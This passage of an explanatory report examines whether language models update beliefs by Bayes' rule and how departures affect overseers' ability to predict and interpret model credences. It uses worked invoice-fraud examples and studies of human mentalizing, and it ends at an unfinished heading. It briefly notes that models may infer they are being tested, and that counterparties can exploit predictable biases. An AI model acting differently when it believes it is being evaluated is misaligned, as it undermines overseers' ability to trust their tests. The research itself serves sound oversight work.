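# Bayesian updating in language models and how predictable it makes them to overseers

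## Beliefs, evidence and Bayes' rule in a language model

Bayesian updating is a way of revising a degree of belief when evidence arrives. It determines how strong the belief should be from how strong it was before and how much the evidence counts for or against it. Researchers have begun to ask whether large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents, revise their beliefs in this way, and whether it matters to anyone else if they do not. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) argue that models that depart from Bayes' rule become "less predictable and interpretable to the humans who oversee or interact with them", because people often reason, and expect others to reason, roughly as the rule prescribes. Elsewhere the paper makes a weaker claim, that such models "may become" less predictable to agents with Bayesian world models.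 Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) had already made the converse claim in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, that more coherent agents are easier to predict for agents who have a similar picture of the world.

### Bayes' rule

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1. The credence before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is

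P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) is the posterior, P(H) the prior, and P(E | H) the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a language model checking invoices has a credence of 0.30 that a certain invoice is fraudulent. It then reads that the supplier changed its bank details the day before the invoice was sent. Such a change precedes 60% of fraudulent invoices and 10% of genuine ones. The overall probability of the change is 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.25, so the posterior probability of fraud is (0.60 × 0.30) / 0.25 = 0.72.

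The odds form gets to the same place with less work. The prior odds of fraud are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, is 0.60 / 0.10 = 6. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

posterior odds = 6 × 0.43 = 2.57

Odds of 2.57 to 1 correspond to a credence of 0.72. This calculation doesn't require P(E), which is convenient with language models because nobody can list every hypothesis that a sentence might bear on. Imran and colleagues therefore compare hypotheses two at a time.

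Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In natural logs, the invoice example becomes −0.85 + 1.79 = 0.94. The 1.79 is the expected update, the change in log odds that Bayes' rule requires, and it is the same whatever the model's prior. The same evidence raises the log odds by 1.79 whether it moves the credence from 0.30 to 0.72 or from 0.90 to 0.98, although the second change in credence is much smaller. If the model's credence went from 0.30 to only 0.60, its observed update would be 1.25, and it would have under-reacted.

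This calculation takes the 60% and the 10% as given. It tests whether the model's update matches the world if those figures come from the company's records, and whether the model is self-consistent if they are its own estimates. A model that believed changed bank details were equally common among honest and dishonest suppliers would be consistent with its own estimates if it didn't update at all. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) examines both and reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt.

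### Why the rule counts as a norm, and for whom

One family of arguments for Bayes' rule concerns betting. Take a human auditor with the credences of the invoice example, who has not yet looked at the bank details and plans to move only to 0.60 if they turn out to have changed. A bookmaker offers three bets at prices the auditor must consider fair:

- $18 for a bet that pays $100 if the details have changed and the invoice is fraudulent
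- $54 for a bet that pays $72 if the details have not changed
- $1 for a bet that pays $4 if they have.

The auditor pays $73 and loses money either way. If the details have not changed, the auditor collects $72 and loses $1. If they have changed, the auditor collects $4 and, now at a credence of 0.60, willingly sells the bookmaker a $100 bet on fraud for $60. That bet cancels the first one, and the auditor has lost $9. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, sets out the general result that someone with a fixed plan for updating is open to some such series of bets if, and only if, the plan departs from Bayes' rule.

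The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that accuracy arguments appeal to the purely epistemic value of a set of credences, such as its closeness to the truth, rather than to money. Bayes' rule gives the posteriors with the best expected accuracy, as judged by a person's prior credences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* points out that the main arguments for updating by Bayes' rule support planning in advance to use the rule, but not actually using it when the evidence comes. Pettigrew adds that the standard versions of these arguments assume the plan has exactly one response to each piece of evidence. This assumption may fail for language models, which often sample their replies at random and so can give different answers to the same evidence on different runs.

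Another objection is that the norm is too demanding for any agent with limited computation, since it requires perfectly precise credences that fit together exactly and full certainty in every logical truth. Some Bayesians reply that an ideal can be worth approaching even if nobody reaches it. Others give up basic norms for change over time, and hold that a person's credences at any moment should depend only on their total evidence at that moment. The strict norm also has trouble with cases like Einstein's in 1915, when he became more confident in general relativity after deriving from it an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. He had a new calculation but no new data, and Bayes' rule as usually understood allows no change of credence without new evidence. A model that writes out pages of reasoning before it answers is in a similar situation, so a change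 in its credence during that reasoning need not be a mistake.

It is less clear how much this dispute matters to the claim about oversight, because an observer can use Bayes' rule to forecast what a model will do without believing that the model should follow it.

### What an update is in a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces lists of numbers called activations, and then gives a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that govern this computation.

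Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, distinguish two ways a model's beliefs could change. Training changes the weights. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same and new text enters the context, the text from which the model computes its next output. Below, "update" means only the second kind of change. Whether training itself resembles Bayesian inference is a separate question. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained models can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but denies that this makes training a Bayesian revision of the weights.

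Because the model's weights are fixed, an investigator can run it from the same starting state with and without the evidence, which nobody can do with a person. Imran and colleagues take the prior from the run without the evidence and the posterior from the run with it. "Before" and "after" can therefore refer to two versions of a text rather than two moments in a conversation.

### Three ways to read a belief

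Researchers have to infer a language model's credences, because nothing in the model is labelled as one. They mainly use its token probabilities, what it states when asked, or its activations.

The token method compares the probabilities the model gives to alternative continuations. Imran and colleagues give the model the words "My favourite author is" and compare the probability of "Jane Austen" with that of "William Shakespeare". They then insert a remark about preferring social observers and compare again. They concede that nobody yet knows whether such numbers track the beliefs a model would act on. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) takes the stricter position that these numbers measure only the probability of tokens in a context, and that calling them beliefs is contentious.

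It is simpler to ask the model for a stated belief, which is the probability or judgement it gives in reply to a question. Anyone who can type to the model can obtain one. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) notes the advantage that the model can reason before giving a number. But that number is generated text and can be uninformative. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes an experiment in which stated confidence was near the maximum whether the answer was right or wrong, while a measure taken from the activations tracked correctness.

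The third method uses a probe, a small separate model that researchers train to predict a hidden fact from the language model's activations. In a card game, the fact might be the opponent's card, which the experimenter knows and the language model has to infer. Sobotka and colleagues call the decoded estimate an internal belief. Since they train the probe to predict the true answer, it recovers the most accurate information that a simple linear readout can find when the language model makes its choice. They note that this doesn't establish whether the language model uses that information.

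These readings can disagree, partly because of how they are measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, studied five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all answering immediately. They held each answer fixed and measured its token probability after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, this change alone reversed whether the token probability or the stated confidence was better calibrated. Differences of this kind may be one reason earlier comparisons disagreed about which is better calibrated.

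Other gaps are harder to attribute to method. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) asked a model, through OpenAI's interface, to state its choice probabilities, and these differed markedly from its token probabilities when it actually chose. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, probes on three open models usually recovered the hidden facts better than the models' own reports did. The gap seems to narrow as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's belief from many different responses. A single stated probability recovered over 90% of that belief's predictive power for the best models, but much less for weak ones.

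### What it takes to count as a belief

Economists measure people's credences by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works on language models, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. They propose looking inside the model instead, and they give four standards, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet to be called a belief.

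Accuracy requires that what a researcher decodes be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Accuracy alone is a weak test, since many other properties correlate with truth in a test set. In one case Herrmann and Levinstein had examined, a probe scored over 80% on common facts but between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences. Coherence requires that the credences obey the laws of probability and stay consistent when a statement is reworded. Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, from geography to arithmetic. Use requires that the representation help determine the model's output. Researchers test for this by altering the representation and checking whether the output changes to match.

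The fourth standard is the one a good probe result is most likely to leave unresolved. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Gemma-2 9B, a small open model, on recommending flights to a user with unknown preferences. One version was trained to copy an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other was trained on the user's true choices. The first picked the same flight as the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. Probes found Bayes-like beliefs about the user in both versions, but the quality of the decoded belief did not predict how close a model's choice probabilities came to the Bayesian ones. When the researchers altered the beliefs, they found signs that the version trained on the Bayesian assistant partly acted on them, but no such signs in the other version.

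Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their standards for internal representations, but they also make sense for the other two readings. The token scores of Kim and Kang do badly on coherence because changing the prompt moves them so far. For stated beliefs, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) has a test of use. If a stated probability is the belief behind a choice, then anyone who knows the probability should learn nothing more about the truth from seeing the choice.

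Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards do not include Bayes' rule. Their coherence standard covers only credences held at a single time. They leave open how credences should change, a question on which philosophers agree less. By their account, a model can therefore have beliefs and still update them in ways that violate Bayes' rule.

### Overseers and interacting parties

An overseer is a person or system responsible for checking a model, with some power to correct or stop it. The developer is one, and needs to predict before release how the model will respond to the kinds of evidence it will encounter in use. Developers have the weights, so they can use all three readings. An outside evaluator sees a limited set of tests and has to judge whether the updates observed there will recur elsewhere. This is especially difficult when the model infers that it is being tested. Imran and colleagues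 expect it to be harder to hide a test from more coherent models.

A monitoring system is software, often another model, that watches a model at work. It has to predict whether the document the model has just read will lead it to take an action that someone should block. The supervising user may be a clerk who approves the payments in the invoice example. The clerk wants to know whether one more email will change the model's answer from "probably genuine" to "hold the payment", and can normally judge this only from what the model writes.

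An interacting party, such as a customer, a negotiator on the other side of a deal or another AI agent, deals with the model without being responsible for it. It needs to foresee how its own words and actions will affect the model. A supplier bargaining with a company's purchasing model, for example, would like to know how much mentioning a rival buyer will raise the model's estimate of a fair price. The company may prefer that the supplier be unable to work this out. Sobotka and colleagues, who have negotiation and policymaking in mind, warn that an opponent who can predict a bias can also exploit it.

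## What it means for a belief update to be predictable

Sobotka and colleagues treat unpredictability as an undesirable consequence of departing from Bayes' rule. But *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) treats predictable belief changes as a sign of such a departure, because a model is not responding properly to evidence if anyone can foresee how its belief will change from its current belief alone. The two positions are compatible because they concern different predictions.

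Someone watching the invoice-checking model might want to predict which way its credence in fraud will move, knowing only that it is now 0.30. They might want to predict where the credence will end up, knowing that the model is about to read about the changed bank details. Or they might already know the credence and want to predict whether the model will hold the payment. A model can be easy to predict in one of these ways and hard to predict in another. Interpretability differs from all three because it works backwards from a change in belief to the evidence behind it.

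### Predicting the change from the present belief

Suppose a Bayesian is about to learn whether E is true. Its average posterior, weighted by how probable it thinks each outcome is, works out as

P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

= P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H)

A Bayesian expects its future credence to equal its present credence on average, which is called the martingale property. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) derives this property. To apply it to language models, He et al. require the average change in credence to be zero whatever the starting credence.

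The calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is cited. In the invoice example, the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to finding changed bank details. If it finds them, its probability of fraud would rise from 0.30 to 0.72. If it doesn't, that probability would fall to 0.16, because 90% of genuine invoices but only 40% of fraudulent ones have no such change. The average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, equals the starting probability: 0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.30.

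The property requires the average change to be zero, but a rise and a fall need not be equally likely. Here the credence will fall three times out of four, but by only 14 percentage points, while the rarer rise is 42 points, so they cancel on average. In Yudkowsky's terms, a strong chance of weak evidence one way balances a weak chance of strong evidence the other way. Someone who bet only on the direction would usually win, even against a perfect Bayesian, so a test of the property has to account for the size of each change. He et al. tried a version of their test that used only the direction, and its results looked random. The test also has to use credences rather than log odds, because the same Bayesian's expected change in log odds is not zero but 0.25 × 1.79 − 0.75 × 0.81 = −0.16.

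The words "by its own lights" matter because an observer may know more than the model does. Suppose an auditor plants a fraudulent invoice as a test. The auditor knows that the chance of changed bank details is 60%, so the expected posterior is 0.60 × 0.72 + 0.40 × 0.16, or about 0.50. The auditor can therefore predict that a perfect Bayesian's credence will rise on average. If the invoice were genuine, it would fall on average, to about 0.22. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* shows the same pattern for two rival hypotheses that start out equally probable. The expected posterior of one is 0.60 if it is true and 0.40 if it is false.

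*What's BLUF?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an unusually effective vaccine. Early estimates of its effectiveness will be too low, and they should climb fairly steadily as studies accumulate. Evaluators often know the answers to the questions they set, so they should expect a good reasoner to drift towards the right answer and should not penalize it for doing so.

A Bayesian's present belief limits how much movement to expect. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures movement as the sum of squared changes in credence, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the credence, so uncertainty is largest at one half. It proves that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. In the invoice example, both are 0.059. If the truth eventually comes out, so that the credence ends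 at 0 or 1, the expected total movement is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, however the evidence arrives. A model that swung between 0.2 and 0.8 a dozen times over this invoice would accumulate at least 4.32. By a bound in the same paper, a Bayesian would do this less than 5% of the time. An overseer could therefore suspect that the model was not updating as a Bayesian would, even without knowing what it had read.

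### Predicting the new belief once the evidence is known

An observer who knows a perfect Bayesian's prior, the likelihood ratio and the evidence can work out its posterior. Augenblick and Rabin make the same point about people in a laboratory. If the experimenter controls everything that a subject sees, there is exactly one correct sequence of beliefs, and any deviation from it is an error by the subject. Before the evidence arrives, an observer can't use a perfect Bayesian's present belief to predict which way that belief will move on average. For an observer who also knows the prior and the likelihoods, the only uncertainty is which evidence will turn up.

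Sobotka and colleagues' argument concerns this kind of prediction, which depends on the observer having the right prior and likelihoods. In their repeated games, the experimenters fix how often each type of opponent plays each action. If one type played action A 80% of the time and the other 20%, then seeing an A should raise the log odds of the first type by log 4, or 1.39. The clerk in the invoice example could get likelihoods from company records. In an ordinary conversation, nobody has a known set of likelihoods, so two observers who both apply Bayes' rule correctly may expect different updates from the same sentence.

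### Predicting an action from a belief

To predict the model's action from its credence, the clerk also needs to know its decision rule. Suppose the model holds any payment for which its credence in fraud is above 0.60. A Bayesian that moves from 0.30 to 0.72 will hold this payment, while a model that under-reacts and stops at 0.50 will let it through. If both had started at 0.90, the same evidence would have taken them to 0.98 and 0.96, and both would have held the payment. With a fixed threshold like this, a wrong forecast of the model's credence leads to a wrong forecast of its action only if the threshold lies between the forecast credence and the actual one.

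A model with perfectly Bayesian beliefs could still act on them erratically. Sobotka and colleagues found a weak link between internal beliefs and actions, which is a reason to study the two separately.

### Updates as slope plus noise

A simple model of updating makes it possible to compare observers who know different things:

observed update = slope × expected update + noise

The noise has a mean of zero and is unrelated to the expected update. A perfect Bayesian has a slope of 1 and no noise. Below, s is the slope, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and M is the mean squared expected update, which reflects how strong the evidence typically is.

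A Bayes-assuming observer forecasts the expected update itself. A fitted observer has measured the slope, and forecasts the slope times the expected update. As a baseline that takes no skill, a third person always forecasts no change. Their mean squared errors are

- Bayes-assuming observer: (s − 1)² × M + σ²
- fitted observer: σ²
- forecast of no change: s² × M + σ².

Each formula comes from squaring the observer's prediction error and averaging. For example, the error of the observer who assumes Bayesian updating is (s − 1) × expected update + noise. Squaring this gives the two terms shown plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the noise is unrelated to the expected update.

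Forecasting that the model will follow Bayes' rule is more accurate than forecasting no change if (s − 1)² is less than s², which is true only if the slope s exceeds one half. At exactly one half, the model moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires, so both forecasts miss by the same amount on average. Below one half, the model under-reacts so severely that the Bayesian forecast is the less accurate one. Neither the noise nor the strength of the evidence affects this threshold. There is no upper limit on the slope, so the Bayesian forecast would still be more accurate even if the model over-reacted threefold.

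The BCC also has a simple meaning here. The sign of an update depends on which of the two hypotheses comes first, so if a dataset includes every pair in both orders, the updates average zero. The variance of the observed updates is then s² × M + σ², the same as the error of the no-change forecast. The fitted observer leaves σ² unexplained, so the share explained is

s² × M / (s² × M + σ²)

which is the square of the correlation between expected and observed updates, or BCC². A BCC of 0.7 therefore means that the fitted observer explains about half the variance. Doubling both the slope and the noise would leave the BCC unchanged, so it cannot show by itself how well the Bayes-assuming observer will do.

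Suppose model A's slope and noise standard deviation are both 0.5, and model B's are both 1. Both models see evidence for which M is 4, which corresponds to a typical likelihood ratio of about 7 in either direction.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| BCC | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Error of Bayes-assuming observer | 1.25 | 1 |
| Error of fitted observer | 0.25 | 1 |
| Error of forecasting no change | 1.25 | 5 |

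Model B is slightly easier to predict for the observer who assumes Bayes' rule. Model A is exactly at the threshold, so assuming Bayes' rule is no more accurate than forecasting no change. The fitted observer's error on model A is a quarter of its error on model B, even though only model A systematically under-reacts.

Model A has this advantage because its updates are small. The fitted observer's error is 20% of the no-change forecast's error for both models, so the two are equally predictable relative to the size of their updates. The absolute error is more useful for predicting where a model's credence will end up. If the forecast is 0.50, a typical upward miss puts model A at 0.62 and model B at 0.73. An overseer who wants to know which documents will move a model most will find the relative error more useful.

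Imran and colleagues considered measuring coherence by the mean squared difference between expected and observed updates, which is the same as the Bayes-assuming observer's error. They preferred the BCC because the squared error favours models that make uninformative predictions. A model that gave every token the same probability would get a perfect score of zero, since its expected and observed updates would both be zero. The BCC, being a correlation, is undefined in that case. They also found that the BCC was steadier when they varied the temperature, which controls how evenly a model's output probabilities are spread.

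### What the noise and the slope can hide

The noise term combines randomness in the model, errors in reading its beliefs, and regular patterns that the observer has not yet noticed. An update is the difference between two readings, so it includes the errors in both. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the update has a standard deviation of 0.71, even if the belief itself moved exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Averaging repeated readings reduces this error. Augenblick and Rabin discuss the same problem in people's reported beliefs. They suggest that if the beliefs themselves are changing at random, large fluctuations may be better seen as a real departure from Bayesian updating.

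Errors in the expected update instead pull the measured slope towards zero. If M is 4 and the observer's estimates of the expected updates have an independent error variance of 1, even a perfect Bayesian would appear to have a slope of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Some apparent under-reaction may therefore come from small errors in the observer's likelihoods.

The simple model also assumes that the prior gets its proper weight. Augenblick and Rabin, following earlier work by Grether, let people misweight the prior as well as the evidence. In log odds, their version is

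posterior = a × prior + s × expected update

where s is again the update slope. If a is below 1, the person neglects the base rate. If a is above 1, the person exaggerates what they already believed, which Augenblick and Rabin treat as a form of confirmation bias. Either way, the change in belief depends directly on the starting belief, so an observer can partly foresee it before any evidence arrives.

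A low slope has a weaker version of this effect. In one of their examples, the correct prior is 0.20 and a piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 in either direction. A Bayesian's expected posterior is 0.20. With a slope of 0.5 it is 0.18, and with half weight on the prior it is 0.29. In their simulation of 20 successive pieces of evidence, a Bayesian's ratio of average movement to average uncertainty reduction would be 1. Giving the evidence three quarters of its proper weight lowered the ratio to 0.73, while giving the prior three quarters of its proper weight raised it to 2.44. On these figures, checking for predictable drift is much better at catching neglect of the prior than under-reaction to evidence.

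### Working back from a belief change to the evidence

Robotics has a similar distinction between predictable and legible motion. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) define predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. If a robot hand reaches straight for one of two objects, its motion is predictable to someone who knows which object is the target, but anyone else may be unable to tell until the hand is well on its way. A hand that bends away from the other object makes the goal clear sooner, but it doesn't move as expected. Their experiments with novice users confirmed that the two properties can conflict in practice.

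Interpretability, the counterpart of legibility for belief updates, is how well an observer can infer the evidence from the change in belief. Overseers need it most when a model reads more than they have time to read. For example, a clerk who sees a model's credence in fraud rise wants to know whether the model has found something serious.

Suppose the invoice model has no noise and a slope of 0.48, which Imran and colleagues measured in 2025 from the token probabilities of a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. The changed bank details move its log odds by 0.48 × 1.79 = 0.86, so its credence rises from 0.30 to about 0.50 instead of 0.72. A clerk who saw only this move and assumed Bayes' rule would infer a likelihood ratio of e^0.86, or about 2.4, when the true ratio was 6. The clerk would think the model had found something mildly suspicious, and might not open the file. A fitted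 observer would divide 0.86 by 0.48 to get 1.79 and recover the true ratio.

If the clerk knows about the bank details but has not seen the model's prior, a credence of 0.50 is still ambiguous. It could come from a model that under-reacts, from a perfect Bayesian with a prior of 0.14, or from a perfect Bayesian with a prior of 0.30 that believed 25% of genuine invoices follow a change of bank details. Only the first model updates incorrectly. The clerk would have to ask for the prior and the likelihoods to tell the three apart.

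Observers may also doubt that they understand the model at all. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes an observer who considers several possible models of an agent, one of which is "unknown". The unknown model gives every possible behaviour the same small probability, so the observer believes it more whenever the agent does something that the other models make very unlikely. In the paper's example, an office robot may be fetching coffee or delivering mail. If its manager is sure that these are the only possibilities, the manager can infer from a path that rules out the mail that the robot is fetching coffee. A manager who allows for other goals, or for a malfunction, may find the same path baffling. Similarly, a clerk who expected 0.72 and sees 0.50 may stop looking for the evidence and decide that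 the model is broken.

Noise makes the backward inference less exact. The fitted observer estimates the expected update by dividing the observed update by the slope, so the error is the noise divided by the slope, with a mean square of σ² / s². This is 1 for both model A and model B. Model A's belief is easier to forecast in absolute terms, but its updates are no easier to interpret, because its noise and its response are smaller in the same proportion. For a model with a slope of 2 and a noise standard deviation of 1, the mean squared error would be 0.25, so an observer who knew that its updates were exaggerated would find them the easiest of the three to interpret. A Bayes-assuming observer would misread this model's updates the most, with a mean squared error of 5.

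### A stubborn model

A model that never changes its credence has a slope of 0 and no noise. Both the fitted observer and the person who forecasts no change predict it perfectly, while the Bayes-assuming observer's error is M, or 4 with the evidence above. The model's BCC is undefined because its credence changes are constant, and a trace of random noise would put it near zero. A perfectly predictable model can therefore have the least coherent score.

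The stubborn model also satisfies the martingale property. Augenblick and Rabin note that someone who ignores a piece of evidence looks just like a Bayesian who never received it. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the evidence, an observer cannot confidently reject the Bayesian hypothesis just because a single sequence of beliefs moved too little. But a stubborn model would be useless for checking invoices, and nobody could tell from its credence what it had read, so an overseer must want more than predictability.

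### An unknown prior

Now suppose a model updates perfectly, but the clerk thinks its prior is 0.30 when it is 0.05. After the bank details, the clerk expects a credence of 0.72, but the model's credence is 0.24. In log odds it moved by exactly 1.79, as the clerk expected, and its slope and BCC are both 1. The error comes entirely from the prior and stays at 2.1 in log odds however much evidence the model sees. An observer can therefore forecast every update correctly and still be wrong about every belief. A single accurate reading of the model's credence, at any stage, would correct the error.

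Such a model may also appear to violate the martingale property. If 30% of invoices are fraudulent, its average credence after checking the bank details will be about 0.08, up from 0.05. Augenblick and Rabin note that anyone who updates correctly from a wrong prior will tend to drift towards the right one. An observer who knows the true rate of fraud could predict this drift and wrongly attribute it to faulty updating.

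### A slope that changes with the topic

The greatest risk to the fitted observer is a model whose slope varies. Suppose the slope is 0.5 on invoices and 1.5 on contracts, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and an M of 4 on both, and the observer tests equal numbers of each. The overall slope is 1 and the BCC is 0.87, so the model looks like a slightly noisy Bayesian. An observer who uses the overall slope has an error of 1.25, the same as one who assumes the model follows Bayes' rule. With a separate slope for each topic, the error falls to 0.25, because most of the apparent noise came from the difference in slope between the two topics.

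Slopes are likely to vary. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. In the language models that Imran and colleagues studied, the slope was lower for evidence the model considered less probable. Pooling can hide such differences. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's datasets, clear over-reaction early and clear under-reaction later nearly cancelled out in the total.

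Applying a slope measured on one topic to another can give worse predictions than assuming Bayes' rule, which means a slope of 1. In the example, using the invoice slope for contracts gives an error of 4.25, compared with 1.25 for assuming Bayes' rule. On an unmeasured topic, a slope from elsewhere improves on the Bayesian assumption only if it is closer to the model's true slope there than 1 is.

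## Why non-Bayesian updating might make a model harder to oversee

Sobotka and colleagues experimented on language models playing games, so their claim about human overseers rests on the psychology they cite. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. People predict other people by treating them as roughly Bayesian.
2. They carry this habit over to language models.
3. Language models depart from Bayes' rule.
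4. People's predictions about language models therefore fail.
5. Failed predictions weaken oversight.

Imran and colleagues found update slopes below 1 in every model they tested, so those models depart from Bayes' rule. This is enough evidence for the argument to proceed. Whether the departure makes a model harder to oversee depends mostly on what observers expect and how they use those expectations.

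### Whether people treat each other as Bayesian

People could be Bayesian without expecting others to be. A clerk might reason carefully but think everyone else is stubborn, or be slow to change their own mind but still expect a colleague to follow the evidence. The argument about oversight depends only on how people expect others to reason, but much of the related research is about how people themselves reason. For example, Hill (2017) found in *Learning Together Slowly* that people learn political facts as "cautious Bayesians".

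The same is true of two of the three works that Sobotka and colleagues cite. David Knill and Alexandre Pouget's 2004 article on the "Bayesian brain" is about how a single brain handles uncertainty in its own senses. The 2024 textbook *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, by Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and Joshua Tenenbaum, is mainly about how people learn and reason, though it also covers how they infer what others think and want.

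The remaining work is about observers. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that an observer has a mental model of how someone with a given goal would act, and runs it backwards to infer the goal:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first term on the right comes from a model of planning. The agent receives a penalty for each step until it reaches its goal, so a rational agent takes a short path. The agent can sometimes choose a worse step by mistake, and a single number sets how reliably it picks the best one.

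In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of an "alien", shown as a moving dot, in a simple maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings reflected routes the alien could have taken but didn't. If it walked around a wall when a gap offered a shorter way to goal B, people thought B less likely. The best version of the model, which let the alien change its goal, had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings, but a crude rule that used only the alien's last move reached 0.96. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule.

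The third experiment is the most relevant to oversight because participants had to make predictions. After seeing an alien make one or more trips, 23 people judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. A model that allowed for a stop along the way correlated at 0.96 with their judgements, compared with 0.54 for a version of the crude rule.

In all three experiments, only the observer uses Bayes' rule. In the models, the alien can see the whole maze and its beliefs always match the world, so it never updates. Baker and colleagues therefore show that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently, but they did not test how people expect others to respond to evidence.

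A later study, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), does include an agent that learns. In it, 16 people saw a hungry student looking for lunch. The student can see a Korean food truck, walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and comes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and had expected to find it behind the building. The study's model treats the student as a Bayesian who updates on whatever comes into view. Over 73 scenarios, its inferences had a correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings of the student's desires and 0.78 with their ratings of the student's beliefs. A version in which the student always knows the truth had no correlation with the belief ratings, so people do attribute beliefs that can be wrong.

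This is still a weak test of whether people expect others to follow Bayes' rule. A simple rule based on the student's movements predicted the belief ratings about as well, at 0.77, though it did much worse on desires. Participants rated what the student believed before setting out, not how far that belief then moved. Looking behind the building also shows for certain what is there, so a student who under-reacts to ordinary evidence would end up with the same belief as a perfect Bayesian. The researchers also excluded five scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved as the student did in them. A language model that departs from Bayes' rule may behave more like the student in those five scenarios than in the other 73.

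The second experiment in the 2017 study better supports the claim about interpretability. Participants knew which food the agent preferred and had to work out from its search where the three food carts were, which they could not see. The Bayesian model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule. People can evidently infer what someone has seen from what they do next, and a clerk makes the same kind of inference when a model's credence in fraud jumps. The inference relies on the agent responding sensibly to what it sees.

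### What people expect of other people's updating

In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) tested these expectations directly by asking participants to predict another person's belief about a factual statement after that person received new information. The statements ranged from general knowledge to politically charged claims. Every participant knew the other person's prior and how accurate the source was. Some also knew what the source had reported, while others predicted the other person's average belief across the possible reports. The researchers compared the predictions with Bayes' rule and with how people in the experiment actually updated.

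When the two people had the same prior, participants expected new information to leave the other person's belief unchanged on average. This matches the martingale property, but it is weak evidence that people think of others as Bayesian, because someone who expected the other person to ignore the information would make the same prediction.

The test is more demanding when priors differ. Suppose the invoice model has a credence of 0.30 that an invoice is fraudulent and an auditor has a credence of 0.60. The auditor puts the chance that the bank details have changed at 0.40, so the auditor should expect the model's credence after the check to average 0.40 × 0.72 + 0.60 × 0.16 = 0.38. If the check were conclusive, the auditor should expect an average of 0.60. In general, people should expect information to bring others closer to their own view, and better information to bring them closer still.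 Agranov and Detkova found that participants expected others to move towards them, even on political questions, but expected hardly any more movement from an accurate source than from a poor one.

The main reason was how participants thought others respond to a given report. They expected other people to update much as they themselves did, but to "underinfer" more strongly than they did, and more strongly than those people actually did. The beliefs they predicted varied little with the quality of the source, as would the beliefs of someone who under-reacts to good evidence. In the paper's wording, others underinfer from their priors, so the bias may also include some neglect of the base rate.

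Participants also correctly expected people who were completely certain to change their minds when they saw contrary evidence. This cannot happen under Bayes' rule, because no finite likelihood ratio can move a credence of 0 or 1.

PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* (2020) describes experiments in which participants thought other people were more capable than themselves of changing their beliefs about whether God exists or whether social media has been bad for dating. This doesn't necessarily contradict Agranov and Detkova's results, since someone can be able to change a belief at will and still respond weakly to evidence.

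The claim that people treat others as roughly Bayesian is therefore too strong. People expect others to change their beliefs in the right direction, but not by much, and with little regard for how good the evidence is.

### From people to language models

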